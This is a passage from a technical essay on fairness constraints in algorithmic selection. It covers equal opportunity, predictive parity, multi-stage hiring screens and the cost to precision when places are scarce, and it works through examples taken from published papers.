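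Conversely, groups with different base rates can have equal true-positive rates at the same threshold. Suppose group A has 100 people with a 0.8 probability of being positive and 100 with a 0.2 probability, while group B has 45 at 0.8 and 90 at 0.1. The base rates are 50% and 33%, but a threshold of 0.5 selects 80% of the positives in each group. In practice, an exact match would be a coincidence.

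A perfect predictor also removes the conflict, whatever the number of places. If there are 150 positives and 100 places, the selector can take two thirds of the positives in each group and still have 100% precision. If there are more places than positives, the selector takes every positive and fills the remaining places with negatives, so the requirement changes neither the true-positive rates nor precision.

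Separate thresholds can raise precision when the score is miscalibrated for one group, because people with equal scores then have different chances of the predicted outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, where fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and a difference of about two points persisted across the scale. A court that detained everyone above a single cutoff would hold some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Setting the women's cutoff two points higher would hold both groups to nearly the same standard of actual risk.

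Equal opportunity produces this kind of gain only if it moves the thresholds in the right direction. Suppose that, in the training course, B applicants who score 0.4 actually have a 0.9 chance of passing. Group B then has 88 positives, and the common threshold selects only 16 of them. Equalising the true-positive rates takes about 26 swaps, each adding an average of 0.1 true positives, and precision rises from 80% to 82.6%. If the score instead overstated the chances of B applicants at 0.4, each swap would lose more true positives than the selector expected. Recorded outcomes can also be wrong, so a score that looks calibrated against them may still misstate applicants' true chances.

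### Equal precision as well

In the training course, equal opportunity made precision unequal. Chouldechova's form of the identity that links precision to the other rates shows what would have to happen for both to be equal. With p for a group's base rate and PPV for its precision,

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same true-positive rate and the same precision, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false-positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds that a group member is a positive. When the lender in the loan example gave both groups a true-positive rate of 0.60 and a precision of 0.75, the false-positive rates were 0.40 for orange applicants and 0.20 for blue ones. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal true-positive rates and equal precision would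 require a false-positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

Equal opportunity and predictive parity can therefore both hold when base rates differ, but not if demographic parity is also required. Garg and colleagues show that if two groups have equal selection rates and equal precision, the ratio of their true-positive rates must be the inverse of the ratio of their base rates. For the training course, where the base rates are 60% for A and 48% for B, A's true-positive rate would have to be 0.8 times B's.

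The identity allows equal true-positive rates and equal precision together, but a selector may not be able to achieve both. With k fixed, equal opportunity determines both thresholds, so equal precision would be a coincidence. To equalize precision as well, a selector would otherwise have to pass over some of the highest-scoring people in one of the groups.

The training course can meet both requirements with its 100 places only by taking about 67 people from A and 33 from B. Precision is then 64% in both groups, and the true-positive rate is 44% in both. The 33 from B are its best applicants, but A's best 67 would have a precision of 80%, so the course has to reject 40 of A's 80 applicants at 0.8 and take about 27 at 0.4 instead. Equal opportunity had already lowered overall precision from 80% to 72%. Requiring equal precision as well lowers it by another 8 points, to 64%, and helps neither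 group, since even B's true positives fall from 24 to about 21.

### Passing over the best candidates

Predictive parity can distort selection in this way even when it is the only requirement. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) work out the best rule for a selector that must have equal precision in two groups but can choose how many people to select. The rule sets a threshold for each group, but one group's threshold may be an upper limit, so the selector takes everyone below it and rejects everyone above it.

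In one simulation, a bank gains 7 units from each repaid loan and loses 3 from each default, so without a fairness requirement it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.3. The larger group has 20,000 applicants, 39% of whom would repay, and the smaller group has 2,000, 60% of whom would repay. Precision is 0.51 in the larger group and 0.63 in the smaller one.

The bank could equalise precision by raising the large group's threshold, but it would lose many profitable loans. It loses the least money by raising that threshold only a little, to 0.37, and bringing precision to 0.56 in both groups. Lending to everyone in the small group would give a precision of 0.60, so to bring it down to 0.56 the bank refuses that group's most reliable applicants, those with a repayment chance above 0.84. It lends to everyone else in the group, including people who are almost certain to default.

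Selecting everyone in a group gives a precision equal to the group's base rate. To reach a shared precision above that rate, the selector drops the people least likely to be positives, as usual. If the shared precision is below the base rate, the selector can keep the most people by dropping those most likely to be positives.

When the simulated groups are the same size, the best rule uses ordinary thresholds, but sets them at 0.44 for the group with the lower base rate and 0.08 for the other. Requiring equal true-positive rates makes it harder for the disadvantaged group to get loans and easier for the advantaged one.

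Baumann and colleagues find a similar effect in COMPAS records, using their own model of reoffending. If missing a future reoffender counts ten times as much as detaining someone who would not reoffend, the best common threshold is a risk of 0.15, and precision is 0.42 for white defendants and 0.50 for non-white defendants. Equalising precision changes the thresholds to 0.27 for white defendants and 0.05 for non-white defendants, and courts would then detain almost all non-white defendants. With the weights reversed, the best common threshold is 0.85. Precision is already 0.92 in both groups at that threshold, so equalising it barely changes the thresholds.

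Equal opportunity does not produce these inversions. A selector can lower a group's expected true-positive rate by rejecting any selected person with some chance of being a positive, so it can start with the people least likely to be positives. This removes as many false positives as possible for the required loss of true positives. Precision, by contrast, falls only when the selector rejects people who are more likely to be positives than the average selected person, or adds people who are less likely.

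### The limit for any method

Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that, for a given set of information about each person, no method can do better than the best group-specific thresholds. The selector therefore cannot avoid the loss of precision by replacing adjusted thresholds on a finished score with a more sophisticated method that uses the same information.

They consider every rule for turning a person's recorded features into a decision, including rules that use lotteries, and judge each by its value to the selector and by a single measure of fairness between groups. A rule is *Pareto-optimal* if no other rule does at least as well on both counts and better on one. They show that every Pareto-optimal rule sets a fixed threshold for each group on the probability that a person is a positive. This holds whether the gap between groups is closed fully or only in part,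 and whether the developer changes the data, the training or the finished score.

The proof is another swap argument. If a rule is not a threshold within some group, we can change its decisions for two kinds of people in that group, who have different probabilities of being positives, so that the group's fairness measure stays the same and the selector gains. The original rule therefore wasn't optimal.

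When true-positive rates must be equal, the thresholds are lower limits. Other measures of fairness can lead to upper limits, especially when selection helps positives but harms everyone else. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a treatment that can save people with a disease but has severe side effects for people without it. In a simulation where the benefit and the harm each count as 1, the best selection rule that keeps the groups' average benefit nearly equal treats the people with *lower* chances of having the disease in one group.

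They also compared their thresholds with a published training method that balances accuracy against equal selection rates, using US census records to predict income. The method had no access to group membership, but when they reconstructed its decisions at a five-point gap in selection rates, it was applying a lower threshold to one group and a higher one to the other, although the cutoffs were blurred. It was also less accurate than explicit thresholds. This is one example, but it suggests that removing group membership from a model does not remove the swaps.

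The theorem covers only one fairness measure at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds. It measures value by fixed gains and losses per decision rather than by precision, though the swap argument leads to the same kind of rule for a selector with k places. It also assumes that the selector knows the true probabilities and can treat groups differently, at least indirectly.

Most importantly, this comparison holds the available information constant. Suppose the training course gives B's 80 applicants at 0.4 another test, which shows that 40 have a 0.7 chance of passing the course and 40 have a 0.1 chance. With a common threshold, the course still selects the same 100 people, with a precision of 80%. Under equal opportunity, it now selects about 65 people from A and 35 from B, and precision is 78.5% instead of 72%. The extra test removes about four fifths of the loss in precision without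 changing the fairness requirement.

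## Hiring pipelines with several tests

Tests cost money, so employers usually run the cheap ones first and save the expensive one for the people who pass. A company might scan résumés, set a coding exercise, phone the people who did well, and then spend a day interviewing those who remain. Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, ask how such an employer can waste as few interviews as possible while giving qualified people in every group the same chance of an interview.

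In this model, a positive is a qualified applicant, and selection means getting an interview. The interview reveals who is qualified, and the employer hires those people. Precision is therefore the share of interviews that lead to a hire, and the average number of interviews per hire is one divided by precision. The employer needs two interviews per hire at 50% precision and 1.25 at 80%.

The earlier tests cost almost nothing and applicants are plentiful, so the employer wants high precision and does not mind losing qualified people. The number of interviews isn't fixed, unlike the 100 places on the training course, so the employer can discard applications at random, which lowers its true-positive rate without changing its precision.

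### One test before the interview

Blum and colleagues give an example with a single test. Qualified people in group A always pass it, but qualified people in group B pass only 80% of the time. Unqualified people in both groups pass half the time. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified.

| Who gets an interview | Interviews | Precision | Interviews per 100 hires | TPR in A | TPR in B |
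|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's passers only | 750 | 66.7% | 150.0 | 100% | 0% |
| All passers | 1,400 | 64.3% | 155.6 | 100% | 80% |
| A random 80% of A's passers, all of B's passers | 1,250 | 64.0% | 156.3 | 80% | 80% |
| A's passers, everyone in B | 1,750 | 57.1% | 175.0 | 100% | 100% |

Interviewing only A's passers takes fewer than six fewer interviews per hundred hires than interviewing all passers, and it excludes 400 qualified people in B who passed the test. An employer that cares only about interviews per hire would still interview only A's passers, even if their precision were only slightly higher than that of B's passers. Requiring the employer to interview everyone who passes would not be enough for equal opportunity, because qualified people in B would still be less likely than those in A to get an interview.

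Only the last two policies in the table satisfy equal opportunity. The better one interviews a random 80% of A's passers. Its precision is 2.7 points lower than that of interviewing A's passers alone, but only 0.3 points lower than that of interviewing all passers.

These losses are small partly because the base rates are equal. If only 100 of B's 1,000 applicants were qualified, the same policy would have a precision of 42.5%, compared with 66.7% for interviewing only A's passers. Most of that drop would come from adding B's passers, since interviewing all passers from both groups would give a precision of 45.3%.

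### The opportunity ratio

The policy generalises to any number of groups. The employer finds the group whose qualified members are least likely to pass and interviews everyone in it who passes. In each other group, it interviews a random share of those who pass. This share, which Blum and colleagues call the *opportunity ratio*, is the pass rate of qualified people in the first group divided by the pass rate of qualified people in the other group. The employer interviews nobody who fails. Blum and colleagues prove that no equal-opportunity policy has higher precision.

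For one test, the proof takes a few lines. In a given group, let s be the chance that a qualified person passes and f the chance that an unqualified person does, with s greater than f. The employer interviews a passer with probability a and a failer with probability b, so

TPR = s × a + (1 − s) × b

FPR = f × a + (1 − f) × b.

It follows that

s × FPR − f × TPR = (s − f) × b.

The right-hand side is never negative, so the false-positive rate is at least f/s times the true-positive rate, and equals it only if the employer interviews no failers. Equal opportunity makes the true-positive rate the same in every group, so it cancels out of the formula for precision. With groups of equal size and q for a group's base rate,

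precision ≤ Σ q / Σ [q + (1 − q) × f/s],

where the sums run over groups. The opportunity ratio reaches this limit, which is 64% in the example. Interviewing half as many passers from every group would reach it too, but would find half as many qualified people.

With m tests, the maximum precision has the same form:

precision = Σ q / Σ [q + (1 − q) × (f₁/s₁) × … × (f_m/s_m)].

The employer now compares the groups' chances of passing every test. It rejects people at random only once, after the first test, and then advances everyone who passes.

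*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) shows, under similar assumptions, that gaps between groups compound with each test. If applicants in the example took two such tests with independent results, a qualified person would have a 100% chance of passing both in A and a 64% chance in B. To equalize these rates, the employer would have to turn away 36% of A's qualified applicants at random, and precision would be 75.7%. With five tests, it would have to turn away about two thirds.

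### Equal opportunity at every stage

A regulator might want each test to satisfy equal opportunity separately, so that it can check any stage without waiting for the final result. Blum and colleagues show that this requirement does not reduce precision. The employer applies the opportunity ratio after every test instead of once. Precision stays the same because random rejection removes qualified and unqualified people in the same proportion.

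Requiring equal true-positive rates at each test, rather than only across the whole pipeline, can lower the overall true-positive rate. Suppose qualified people in group A pass the first test 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time, while in group B the rates are 60% and 90%. In both groups, 54% of qualified people pass both tests, so the overall rates are already equal. To equalize the rates at each test, the employer has to lower A's rate to 60% on the first and B's to 60% on the second, and only 36% of qualified people reach the interview. The employer then needs 50% more applicants to make the same number of hires, but no more interviews.

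Whether this is harmless depends on whether the employer can consider more applicants at no extra cost. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) studies a selector who has a limited number of places at each stage and a fixed number at the end, and who learns more about people as they advance. It uses census, COMPAS and German credit records, artificially split into two stages. In some cases, requiring fairness only at the end gave up to 1.6 times the precision of requiring it at both stages, equivalent to 80% rather than 50%. The main results are for demographic parity, but the paper reports the same pattern for equal opportunity. The loss was usually much smaller when the selector knew people's group from the first stage.

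The two results are compatible. When the final number of people selected is fixed, a lower true-positive rate means lower precision, whereas the employer in Blum and colleagues' model waits for more applicants.

Requiring equalized odds at every stage can reduce precision to the base rate, even with unlimited applicants. In another of Blum and colleagues' examples, the first test passes three quarters of qualified people and no unqualified people in group A, but its results are random for group B. The second test is random for A and works for B as the first does for A. If the employer uses only the informative test for each group, both groups have a true-positive rate of 75% and a precision of 100%, which satisfies equalized odds overall. Requiring equalized odds at each stage makes both tests useless, because each test must then be as inaccurate for every group as it is for the group it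 predicts worst. Requiring equal opportunity at every stage instead would keep precision at 100%, with a true-positive rate of 56%.

Equalized odds can be wasteful with one test as well. In the example with 1,000 applicants per group, the best policy that satisfies it interviews everyone in B who passes, 80% of those in A who pass and 20% of those in A who fail. The employer knows that everyone in A who fails is unqualified, but interviews 50 of them to match B's false-positive rate. Precision is 61.5%.

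### When the employer may not use the group

The opportunity ratio treats people with the same test result differently depending on their group, which American law on employment tests makes hard to defend. A group-blind employer has to choose one probability for all passers and one for all failers. With a single test, the gap in true-positive rates is then

(s_A − s_B) × (a − b).

If qualified people pass at different rates in the two groups, this is zero only when a equals b. In that case the employer treats applicants who pass and those who fail alike, so the test has no effect on who is selected.

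Blum and colleagues illustrate this with a test that no unqualified person passes, and that qualified people pass every time in group A and half the time in group B. An employer who can use group membership can equalise true-positive rates by interviewing half of A's passers and all of B's, with a precision of 100%. If the employer can't use group membership, precision falls to the base rate. With several tests, precision can be higher if one test favours A and another favours B, because the employer can combine them so that the gaps cancel out.

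### Turning qualified people away by lottery

In the one-test example, the opportunity ratio reaches equality only by making A worse off. Compared with interviewing everyone who passes, it turns away 100 qualified people in A who passed and, with the same 2,000 applicants, gives no additional people in B an interview.

Qualified people in B do gain from the lottery if the employer has a hiring target and can find enough applicants. To hire 900 people, an employer that interviews everyone who passes needs 2,000 applicants, and hires 500 from A and 400 from B. With the opportunity ratio, it needs 2,250 applicants and hires 450 from each group. B gains far more if the employer would otherwise have interviewed only A's passers.

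The lottery is needed partly because the tests give only a pass or a fail, just as the lender has only a yes or a no. An employer with test scores could instead turn away the lowest-scoring applicants from A who passed.

Making the test more accurate for B would be better still. *Efficient Candidate Screening Under Multiple Tests and Implications for Fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2020) shows that when tests are noisier for one group, an employer cannot give everyone the same number of tests, apply the same decision rule and get the same outcomes. Giving that group more tests can equalise all the error rates. In the one-test example, suppose B's applicants took three versions of the test with independent results and had to pass at least two. Qualified people in B would then pass 89.6% of the time, and unqualified people would still pass half the time. The employer would turn away about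 10% of A's passers at random instead of 20%, and precision would rise from 64.0% to 65.4%. The drawback is that B's applicants would have to take three tests while A's take one.

### Hiring search and shortlists in 2025

Two papers from 2025 bring the subject closer to how companies hire, but neither has equal opportunity as its main constraint.

Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh (2025), in *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints*, model an employer who interviews candidates one at a time, pays for each interview and can stop at any time. They mostly study quotas and demographic parity, which they define as hiring equal expected numbers from two groups. Both constraints only have to hold on average over many searches. The best policy under parity adds a fixed bonus to the value of every candidate in one group and subtracts the same amount in the other, so it keeps the order of candidates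 within each group. It needs randomness only to choose between two ways of breaking ties, so chance plays a much smaller role than in the opportunity ratio. Their model also allows constraints that count only high-quality candidates. These come closer to equal opportunity and prevent an employer from complying through token interviews.

Their numbers come from simulations with invented data, in which 60 candidates, half from each group, compete for up to 20 jobs. When interviews understated the disadvantaged group's quality by 30%, the unconstrained employer hired about ten more people from the other group on average. Parity removed this difference and lowered the employer's gain, measured as the apparent quality of hires minus interview costs, by less than 6%. Parity raised the gain when measured by true quality, but the simulation assumes that the groups are equally good and the interviews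 are biased, which made this result likely. When the bias was severe, parity could leave jobs unfilled, and a looser quota worked better.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, use hiring records for 799,108 applicants to 3,608 jobs at eight American technology firms. They study *equal selection*, a constraint that puts equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist whatever their shares of the applicants. They trained one model to imitate the firms' screeners and another to imitate the hiring managers, then simulated the effect of the constraint on jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of applicants for these jobs and, in the simulation, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of the finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%.

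Even without bias, managers' later hiring decisions undid part of the constraint's effect. To fill half the shortlist with women, the screener must go further down its ranking of women than of men. The more the manager agrees with the screener, the more often the manager rejects those extra women. Parasurama and Ipeirotis therefore propose shortlisting men and women whom the manager is likely to rate similarly. In their simulations, this raised women's share of hires the most and lowered the quality of hires only slightly. But the firms' records contain no measure of job performance, so Parasurama and Ipeirotis used artificially generated quality scores.

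They also tried requiring equalized odds, which includes equal opportunity. This barely changed who was hired, because the screening model's error rates were already almost the same for men and women. This is the closest either paper comes to testing equal opportunity on real applicants, but a "positive" here is someone a recruiter had put through, who may not be someone who would do the job well.

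### Pass rates that nobody has measured

Blum and colleagues assume that the employer knows how often qualified and unqualified people in each group pass each test. Given those rates, their theorem identifies the equal-opportunity policy with the highest precision and gives that precision. It does not show how much real employers would lose, and the paper contains no hiring data. The multi-test formula also assumes that, among equally qualified people in a group, passing one test does not change the chance of passing the next. But someone who freezes in a phone interview may well freeze in the coding exercise too.

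An employer that interviews only applicants who pass cannot learn from its own records how often qualified people pass, just as the lender cannot tell which refused applicants would have repaid. A wrong guess about this rate mainly harms fairness. If qualified people in B actually pass 70% of the time and the employer still uses a ratio of 0.8, the true-positive rates are 80% in A and 70% in B, while precision is 62.5%, compared with 62.2% at the correct ratio.

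To measure the rate, the employer would have to interview some people who failed. In the one-test example, 350 people in B fail, of whom 100 are qualified. Interviewing a random 70 of the 350 would find about 20 qualified people and place the pass rate among B's qualified people between roughly 0.75 and 0.86. Precision in that round of hiring would fall from 64.0% to 62.1%, which is more than the 0.3-point difference between interviewing everyone who passes and using the opportunity ratio.

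## Few places and unequal information

Equal opportunity lowered the training course's precision from 80% to 72%. Precision can fall much further when places are few and the selector recognises positives much more easily in one group than in the other. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that the price of fairness then has no upper limit. One of their measures of this price is the most true positives the selector could find without the requirement, divided by the most it could find with it. When the number of places is fixed, this equals the precision without the requirement divided by the precision with it.

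Such limits are common. For example, no university can give every student a scholarship. But Goethals, Delaney and colleagues point out in *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) that most existing tools for fair machine learning ignore these limits.

### A programme for gifted children

Suppose a city has 99 places in a programme for gifted children. Districts A and B each have 1,000 children, of whom 100 are gifted. Every child in A has taken a test that identifies the gifted ones perfectly. Nobody in B has taken it, so the city gives every child there a score of 10%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but the city cannot use B's scores to tell which children are gifted.

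| Selection | From A | From B | True positives | Precision | TPR in A | TPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 99 | 0 | 99 | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Demographic parity | 49.5 | 49.5 | 54.5 | 55% | 49.5% | 5% |
| Equal opportunity | 9 | 90 | 18 | 18.2% | 9% | 9% |
| Lottery among all 2,000 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 9.9 | 10% | 5% | 5% |

(The fractions are averages, as when a coin toss decides the last place.)

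Each child the city takes from A is gifted and raises A's true-positive rate by one point. Each child from B raises B's rate by a tenth of a point on average, so the city has to take ten children from B for every one from A to keep the rates equal. Compared with the common threshold, 90 fewer gifted children from A get places and 9 more from B do. The formula for small adjustments doesn't help here, because no child in B scores near the threshold and each of the 90 swaps loses 0.9 of a true positive on average.

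The same reasoning works for any base rate p that the two groups share. If the city takes x children from A, it takes x/p from B, and the two numbers must add up to k. So x = kp/(1 + p), and the selection contains 2x true positives. Without the requirement it would contain k, provided A has that many. The price is therefore

k / 2x = (1 + p) / (2p).

Requiring equal opportunity divides precision by 5.5 when the base rate is 10%, by 50.5 when it is 1%, and by about 500 when it is 0.1%. With a base rate of p, precision under equal opportunity is 2p/(1 + p), which is always less than twice the precision of a lottery.

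Requiring equal opportunity reduces the number of gifted children selected only when places are scarce. With 200 places and no requirement, the city would select every gifted child in A and fill the remaining places from B. It would select 3.0 times as many gifted children as it would under the requirement. With 500 places, the ratio would be 1.5. With 1,100, the city could take every gifted child in A and everyone in B, so the requirement would not reduce the number of gifted children selected.

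It also depends on the city knowing nothing about B. Suppose B's teachers can name 100 children, half of whom are gifted. The city then takes 33 children from A and 66 of the named children from B. The true-positive rate is 33% in both districts, and precision is 67% instead of 18%.

### More places for the group the selector knows less about

In this example, equal opportunity moves more places to B than demographic parity does, although demographic parity is usually the stricter requirement.

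Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the reversal holds generally when base rates are equal and the scores meet a condition called *tail dominance*. This means that for every score above some level, at least as large a share of A as of B scores higher. If both groups' thresholds lie above that level, equal opportunity selects at least as large a share of B as of A. Suppose the selector takes the same top share of each group. A's people score at least as high as B's at every rank, so A's true-positive rate is at least as high. If it is higher, the selector can equalise the rates only by taking more people from B and fewer from A.

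In the paper's simulations, equal opportunity reduces precision by a much smaller factor than in the gifted programme. In one simulation, two groups of equal size each contain about 23 positives per 10,000 people, there are places for 1% of the population, and one group's scores have ten times the variance of the other's. (The paper's text gives 23 per 1,000, but the probabilities it reports imply 23 per 10,000.) Without a fairness requirement, every place goes to the group with the more varied scores. Under equal opportunity, that group gets slightly more than a quarter of the places, and precision falls from 1.6% to 1.1%, a factor of about 1.5.

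Another simulation has places for 15% of the population and applies *max-min fairness*, which maximises the number of true positives per member in the group where that number is lowest. This rule is equivalent to equal opportunity when base rates are equal and places are scarce. Under it, the selector loses about 8% of its true positives. Equal opportunity would lose less, because base rates differ in this simulation and equal opportunity leaves more places to the group with the higher base rate than max-min fairness does.

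### Two rules with a limited price

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two weaker requirements. The first is *achievable equal opportunity*. For each group, work out how many true positives the selector would find if it gave that group every place. This is the group's achievable count. The requirement is that

true positives found in the group / achievable count of the group

be the same for all groups. When there are places for everyone, the achievable count is simply the number of positives, and the rule becomes ordinary equal opportunity.

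With all 99 places in district A, the gifted programme would find 99 gifted children, compared with an average of 9.9 if all the places were in B. The city meets the requirement by splitting the places evenly, which finds half as many in each district. Precision is then 55%, and giving every place to A would find 1.8 times as many gifted children. For a base rate p, this ratio is 2/(1 + p), so it stays below 2 however rare gifted children are.

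With m groups, achievable equal opportunity keeps at least 1/m of the true positives that the selector would find without the requirement. If there are k places, at least one group receives k/m or more. The best k/m people in that group include at least 1/m of the positives among its best k, which is its achievable count. Because the requirement equalizes this fraction across groups, the selector finds at least 1/m of every group's achievable count. Together, the achievable counts are at least as large as the number of true positives found without the requirement. Bachmat and Livni Navon also give an example in which the requirement reduces the number of true positives by a factor arbitrarily close to m, so no better guarantee is possible.

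Their second proposal adapts *proportional fairness* from research on dividing resources. The selector chooses the rule that maximises

Σ w × log(true positives per member of the group),

where the sum runs over groups and w is a group's share of the population. They show that this equals the logarithm of the total number of true positives minus a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the groups' shares of the population and their shares of the true positives. A selector can thus accept some inequality if it finds enough additional positives.

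For two groups of equal size, proportional fairness maximises the product of their true positives. The gifted programme would again divide its places evenly. In general, the rule keeps at least half of the true positives if the groups are the same size and the score is calibrated. If the sizes differ, the guaranteed fraction is the population share of the group that gives up places. This guarantee is weak when that group is small. For example, if the well-understood group gives up places and makes up a tenth of the population, the rule is guaranteed to keep only a tenth of the true positives.

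Both rules preserve precision by giving up the equality the original requirement was meant to secure. With the places split evenly, a gifted child in A is ten times as likely to get one as a gifted child in B. Bachmat and Livni Navon reason that the remaining positives are out of the selector's reach, so they should not affect the requirement. But those in B are out of reach because nobody tested them. Anyone who thinks selectors should carry the burden of uncertainty will object that, under achievable equal opportunity, the less a city knows about a district, the less it has to do there.

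### When no fair rule beats accepting everyone

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. A selector can reach some accuracy without assessing anyone, by accepting everybody or rejecting everybody, whichever makes fewer mistakes. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Non-trivial Accuracy in Presence of Fairness Constraints* (2022) that for some populations, no rule that satisfies equal opportunity exactly can be more accurate than that, even if it uses lotteries.

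In one of their examples, scaled up to 800 people, the first group has 300 people with a 45% chance of being positives and 100 with a 75% chance. The second group has 200 people at 75% and 200 at 80%. A selector that counts false positives and false negatives equally accepts the 500 people above 50%. Its accuracy is 68.75% and its precision is 77%, but it finds all the positives in the second group and only 36% of those in the first. Under equal opportunity, its most accurate option is to accept all 800 people, which lowers both accuracy and precision to 65%.

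The loss of precision is less serious than it sounds, because much of it comes from accepting 300 more people. If the selector has exactly 500 places, equal opportunity lowers precision from 77% to 68.5%, still above the 65% a lottery would give.

According to Pinzón and colleagues, the problem cannot occur if each group contains some people who are more likely than not to be positives and some who are less likely than not. In their example, nobody in the second group is below 50%. The gifted programme also fails this condition, because nobody in B is above 50%. Rejecting all 2,000 children would make 200 mistakes. Selecting one gifted child from A and ten children from B corrects two of those mistakes but adds nine, so every fair selection is less accurate than selecting nobody.

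Most real scores probably meet the condition when positives are reasonably common, but when positives are rare, as in the simulations above, often nobody scores above 50%. Meeting the condition guarantees only that some fair rule beats the trivial one, possibly by a very small margin.

### How a tolerance can exclude a whole group

Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2021), in *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models*, also argue that equal opportunity fits poorly when few people are chosen, but because it demands too little. In their model, applicants arrive one at a time and the employer accepts or rejects each until it has filled its positions. They allow a small gap between the groups' true-positive rates and prove that an employer that maximizes precision may then reject everyone in one group and accept only top scorers from the other. This happens if higher thresholds always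 improve precision and the share of qualified people with the top score is no larger than the permitted gap.

The gifted programme shows how both complaints can be right. With five places and a permitted gap of 0.05, the city can give all five to A, because the true-positive rates are then 5% for A and 0% for B. Precision is 100%. Exact equality would require ten children from B for each one from A, with an average precision of 18.2%. With 99 places, the same tolerance raises precision only to about 22%. A limit on the ratio of the two rates, rather than the difference between them, would never let the city exclude B.

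Khalili and colleagues tested their argument on American credit scores for white and black borrowers, 12% of whom were black. They added a limit on how long the selector could wait for a near-perfect score. With a permitted gap of 0.01, the chance that a place went to a black applicant who would repay was 4.2%, and the chance that it went to a white applicant who would repay was 94.7%. Tightening the gap to 0.001 changed these figures to 5.8% and 93.1%. Precision was 98.9% in both cases.

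Their alternative, *equal selection*, requires each place to be equally likely to go to a qualified person from either group. It brought the chance for each group to about 48% and lowered precision to 96.6%. The loss was small because the selector was picking very few people from a large pool, so even the black applicants it had to select to meet the requirement had high scores.

Equal selection has a different aim from equal opportunity. Khalili and colleagues describe 100 qualified applicants competing for three positions, 90 from one group and ten from the other. Exact equal opportunity gives all 100 the same chance, so the smaller group can expect 0.3 of a position. Equal selection gives that group half the positions, which makes a qualified person in it nine times as likely to succeed as one in the larger group. Someone who wants a diverse selection may prefer equal selection, but someone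 who wants equally qualified people to have equal chances will not.

### Learning more about the second group

The city could also test the children in B. If the test worked as well there as in A, equal opportunity would split the places evenly between gifted children, and precision would be 100%.

Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, prove that this kind of information never hurts. They call a new calibrated score a *refinement* of an old one if, for every value v, the people whose old score was v have new scores that average v. The teachers' list in the gifted programme is a refinement. It splits B's children, who all had a score of 10%, into 100 with a score of 50% and 900 with about 5.6%, and the average is still 10%.

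If the new score refines the old one within each group, then at any selection rate precision and the true-positive rate are at least as high as before. It follows that the best result a selector can get under equal opportunity cannot fall:

1. Take the best pair of thresholds on the old scores and note the true-positive rate they give.
2. Find the thresholds on the new scores that give the same rate. They select the same number of people in each group or fewer.
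3. The selector therefore finds as many true positives as before, with no more false positives.

The model does not fix the number of places, but the argument also applies when the number is fixed. Any places left over after the second step can go to more people in both groups, which raises the shared true-positive rate and therefore the number of true positives.

The definition has to be this strict because a score can be more informative overall and still be worse for the selector. Garg, Kim and Reingold measure the information in a calibrated score z as 1 − 4 × the average of z(1 − z), which is 1 if every score is 0 or 1, and 0 if every score is 1/2. They compare a score that gives 60% of people 1/3 and the rest 3/4 with one that gives 25% of people 0 and the rest 2/3. The second contains twice as much information (0.33 against 0.17), but much of it is about people nobody would select.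 With places for 40% of people, precision is 75% with the first score and 67% with the second.

One way to combine two calibrated scores is to sort people by the pair of values they received and use the frequency of positives for each pair as the new score. The new score refines both originals. This method requires recorded outcomes for every pair that occurs, which may be hard to get for a small group.

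Equal opportunity makes such information more valuable to the selector. Perfect test results for B would add 81 true positives under equal opportunity and about 45 under achievable equal opportunity. They would add none under a common threshold, because the city already fills its places with gifted children from A under that rule. So although a common threshold has the highest precision today, it gives the city no reason to find out who is gifted in B.

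### Affirmative information

Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, proposes collecting more data about applicants from groups with lower base rates, and calls this *affirmative information*. Even when a lender knows equally much about both groups, uncertainty works against the group with the lower average. In Reich's model, the expected score of a person with true ability a is

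(1 − γ) × group average + γ × a,

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. Suppose γ is one half and the group averages are 0 and −1. Two people with the same true ability of 1 then have expected scores of 0.5 and 0. If better data raise γ to 0.8 for the second group, the second person's expected score rises to 0.6.

Reich proves that when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, the group with the lower base rate can have a true-positive rate at least as high as the other group's only if it makes up a larger share of the people selected than of the positives, or if predictions for it are more accurate, both for the people the lender accepts and for those it rejects. Lowering the group's threshold works by raising its share of the people selected, and gathering data can work by making predictions for the group more accurate.

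Reich used an American survey to predict whether people would report being able to pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. Among people educated beyond high school, 93% reported that they could, compared with 89% of the rest. Scores based only on assets, debt and income gave the less educated group a lower true-positive rate at every threshold. Reich compared two ways of addressing this. The first lowered that group's threshold until the rates were equal. The second kept the threshold and rebuilt the group's scores with many more survey answers, about subjects such as food security and family structure. The second method led to a higher share of loans repaid at every threshold.

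Part of that advantage comes from not imposing equal opportunity. At a given threshold, the extra data often raised the less educated group's true-positive rate, but by less than the lowered threshold did. But the results differed when Reich let a profit-seeking lender choose its thresholds again. Under the equality requirement, the lender raised its standards for the more educated group, and the two groups' true-positive rates became equal at a level between their earlier rates. With the extra data, the more educated group's rate hardly changed, and the less educated group's rate was higher than under the requirement, except when defaults cost the lender little.

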